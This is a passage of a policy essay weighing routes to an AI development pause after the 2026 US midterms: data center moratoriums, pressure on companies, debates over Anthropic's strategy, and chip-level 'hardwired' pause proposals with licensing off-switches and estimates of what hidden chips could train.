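No prominent supporter of a pause lost a close general election in 2026, so the effect of such a loss is still unknown. One could easily lose in 2028. If that happens in a normal year, consultants will blame the candidate's support for a pause whether or not it mattered, just as campaigners now claim more for the pause as an election issue than El-Sayed's victory supports.

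### Laws that leave frontier training alone

Voters who are angry about AI are often angry about electricity bills, jobs or the chatbots their children use. Politicians who want their votes will offer help with those problems. *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, the Center for Humane Technology's guide for candidates, suggests remedies that include tax breaks for companies that retain workers, product liability, protections for children and mandatory testing before release, but it does not suggest a pause. Congress could pass all of these remedies without limiting which models companies can train.

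Many voters seem to see a data center moratorium as the way to stop AI, and a moratorium does have some effect on training. Suppose a company planned to double its computing power next year, and moratoriums blocked 45 percent of the increase, the share of planned US growth that Goldman Sachs thought they might affect. The company would end the year with 155 percent of today's computing power instead of 200 percent, a little over a fifth less than planned. It could protect its next training run by leaving less capacity for customers, so training might be the last thing affected. Analysts told Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, that AI spending would probably stay robust in 2027.

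A local moratorium is also a poor substitute because it can end even if nobody has learned anything about controlling AI. For example, a town may lift its ban when the developer pays for a new power line.

Newton describes how a similar backlash against social media companies achieved very little. Congress was furious with them for about four years from 2018. It held hearings, heard from a whistleblower with tens of thousands of pages of internal documents, and passed a TikTok ban that nobody enforced. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thinks the first mistake was the lack of a coherent goal. Legislators treated privacy, propaganda, bullying and addiction as one problem called social media, and never agreed on a solution. Juries and state attorneys general eventually did more than Congress.

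Pause campaigners can use this story too, because they at least have a definite goal. They can also defend a moratorium as a useful addition to a pause, because it limits how many computers companies could use when the pause ends and brings in allies who would not attend a protest about superintelligence.

Still, evidence from 2026 supports this argument against the electoral route more than any other. Voters in 40 places restricted data centers or otherwise decided against the industry, but none of those votes stopped a training run. The campaign's allies may also leave once they get cheaper electricity.

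### Persuading companies and officials directly

A company can stop a training run much faster than Congress can, which matters a great deal if time is short. Newton reports that most industry leaders expect hugely powerful systems within about two years, which could be before the next president takes office. The nonprofit evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks in October 2026 as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the acceleration now came from the company's use of AI in its own research.

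Events inside the companies have also moved their leaders quickly. Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the executives' September calls for a slowdown followed Jacob Coxon's resignation. The executives made those calls before any vote had taken place.

Officials have responded to direct pressure as well, even under a president who mocks the danger. In June Trump signed an order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models and early government access to them. In October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force met for the first time, commissioned a report on AI's risks and asked an official to set up incident reporting.

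None of this stopped development. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely, and Huamani and Chan list competition, profit and Trump's opposition as obstacles. They also quote Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, who suggested that AI companies might measure success as airlines do, by how long they go without a crash. The idea is appealing, but airlines also have a regulator that can ground their planes.

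The two routes also depend on each other. An executive has more reason to accept limits if she expects Congress to impose worse ones, and Amodei published his plan for legislation four weeks after Democrats won both chambers. He had called for a slowdown before the vote, so the election can't be his main reason for wanting one, but it may have made a detailed bill seem worth writing. Someone who thinks the crucial period will be over by 2028 should probably still concentrate on companies, but elections are much more attractive to someone with a longer horizon.

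### Stop everyone, or keep the most careful company ahead

Safety advocates also disagree about what they want from AI companies. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a choice between convincing developers to stop advancing AI and making sure the most responsible ones are in the lead.

Amodei defends the second approach as a middle way between refusing to build AI and building it recklessly fast. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) suggests that, in practice, Anthropic would race to build the most capable AI it thought it could control, stop to use its lead for alignment research, and then finish development using what it had learned.

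CA23 considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed but acknowledges that it is one of very few complete plans for getting through the dangerous period. It also grants that commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy, and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month when the company needs to use it, which is not long to solve a problem that researchers have worked on for years.

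Others object to the plan on moral grounds. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is unsure whether it can be right to build something that threatens everyone because you would do it more safely than a competitor, but he is sure that anyone who does so must also do everything possible "to *change the circumstances*". In November the Center for AI Safety led a public statement that accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while it "races to build it first" (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week. Anthropic sold its shares the day after the statement appeared and raised more than $81 billion.

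The case for a pause depends largely on how hard the safety problem is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks Anthropic looks great if the problem is difficult but its methods can solve it, and that things look grim for everyone if they can't. Having a careful company in the lead helps only if those methods can solve the problem, while a pause helps either way, provided that it is long enough and everyone observes it.

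A person could therefore want a pause for all companies and still prefer Anthropic to lead if governments won't impose one. The disagreement is sharper over the choice of allies. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Shapira in *Holly Elmore exposes AI doom enablers*, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." But Anthropic is the best-known donor to the largest network supporting candidates who favor safety rules, so pause campaigners who agree with Elmore will have to raise money elsewhere.

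### "Pause to do what?"

Dwarkesh Patel objects more to the timing of the pause Sanders demands than to the principle of pausing. He would support a pause just before AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly, so that developers could make sure those systems were "capable enough to align their successors". According to Tech Times UK, he also warned that a global pause could be difficult to sustain.

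Joe Carlsmith, whom Elmore has called a sellout, works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he argues that safe development requires progress on safety, the ability to judge how dangerous a system is, and the ability to hold back when necessary. A pause provides only the last of these, but it gives people time to work on the other two. El-Sayed's requirement that scientists certify safety gives that work a goal, though he would still need to pay researchers and give them access to models.

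Patel's plan depends on someone recognizing the right moment to pause, which is difficult in practice. METR got unusually good access to Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A senator reading the public version can't tell how close the moment is. The government would also need a law, an agency and inspectors in place before it arrived, so pausing at the last responsible moment would take most of the preparation that a pause today would require.

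His warning that computing power would build up during a pause is harder to answer. To address it, campaigners would have to seek limits on chips as well as training, which voters who like a "temporary pause" may not expect.

### Rivals who continue in secret

Opponents also fear that a country could sign a treaty and keep developing AI in a hidden data center. To prevent this, Krueger proposes a "hardwired" pause, which he developed with a team of 26 researchers. Chip factories would switch from making chips that can train AI to making "inference-only" chips, which would run only finished models that the authorities had approved. A government that stole or smuggled these chips could use today's AI but not build anything better.

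The plan would also meet Patel's objection about hardware, because the chips that piled up during the pause would be useless for training. AI companies could keep selling their current products, so Krueger thinks the plan would not wreck the economy.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a related design in which the chip requires a license. The chip generates a random number, and the licensing authority uses a secret key to sign a license for that number. The chip then checks the signature against a matching public key built into its circuits. Because the number is different each time, an owner can't reuse an old license. Even after 36 trillion licenses, the chance that a new number matches an earlier one is about one in 10²⁵.

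The mathematics is sound, but the owner has the chip in his own laboratory and can try to alter the circuits that do the checking. Training and inference also use much the same arithmetic, so designers would have to prevent anyone from combining many inference chips to do the forbidden training.

The chips that already exist are a more immediate problem. Krueger's team estimates that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of them. Suppose there are 20 million chips and 0.1 percent, or 20,000, are missed. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 chip achieves in training, together they would reach 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks. That is the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take four years. Secret developers could therefore produce something like the models of 2023 but would struggle to overtake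 the current frontier, unless they found much more efficient training methods or had newer chips. The estimate also assumes that governments cooperate, and a government that wanted to cheat would hide its own chips.

Making new training chips in secret would be much harder. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* explains that the best AI chips require a type of machine that only the Dutch company ASML makes and that costs about $200 million. The machines have remote kill switches, mostly in case China invades Taiwan. China could still make less advanced chips with older equipment, and could do so openly if it refused to join a pause. Krueger says his plan doesn't require trusting China. That is partly true, but someone would still have to persuade China to take part or accept that it would keep developing AI, though more slowly.

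The plan would also let whoever approved models for the chips decide which AI anyone could run, including models unrelated to superintelligence. Many supporters of a pause on training might not want a government to have that power.

The 2026 election results do not show whether a pause built into AI chips would work. Voters can elect people willing to try one, and Congress could order Nvidia to change its designs. But Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, in factories that use machines from the Netherlands, so even a president who had campaigned on such a pause would first have to persuade other governments.
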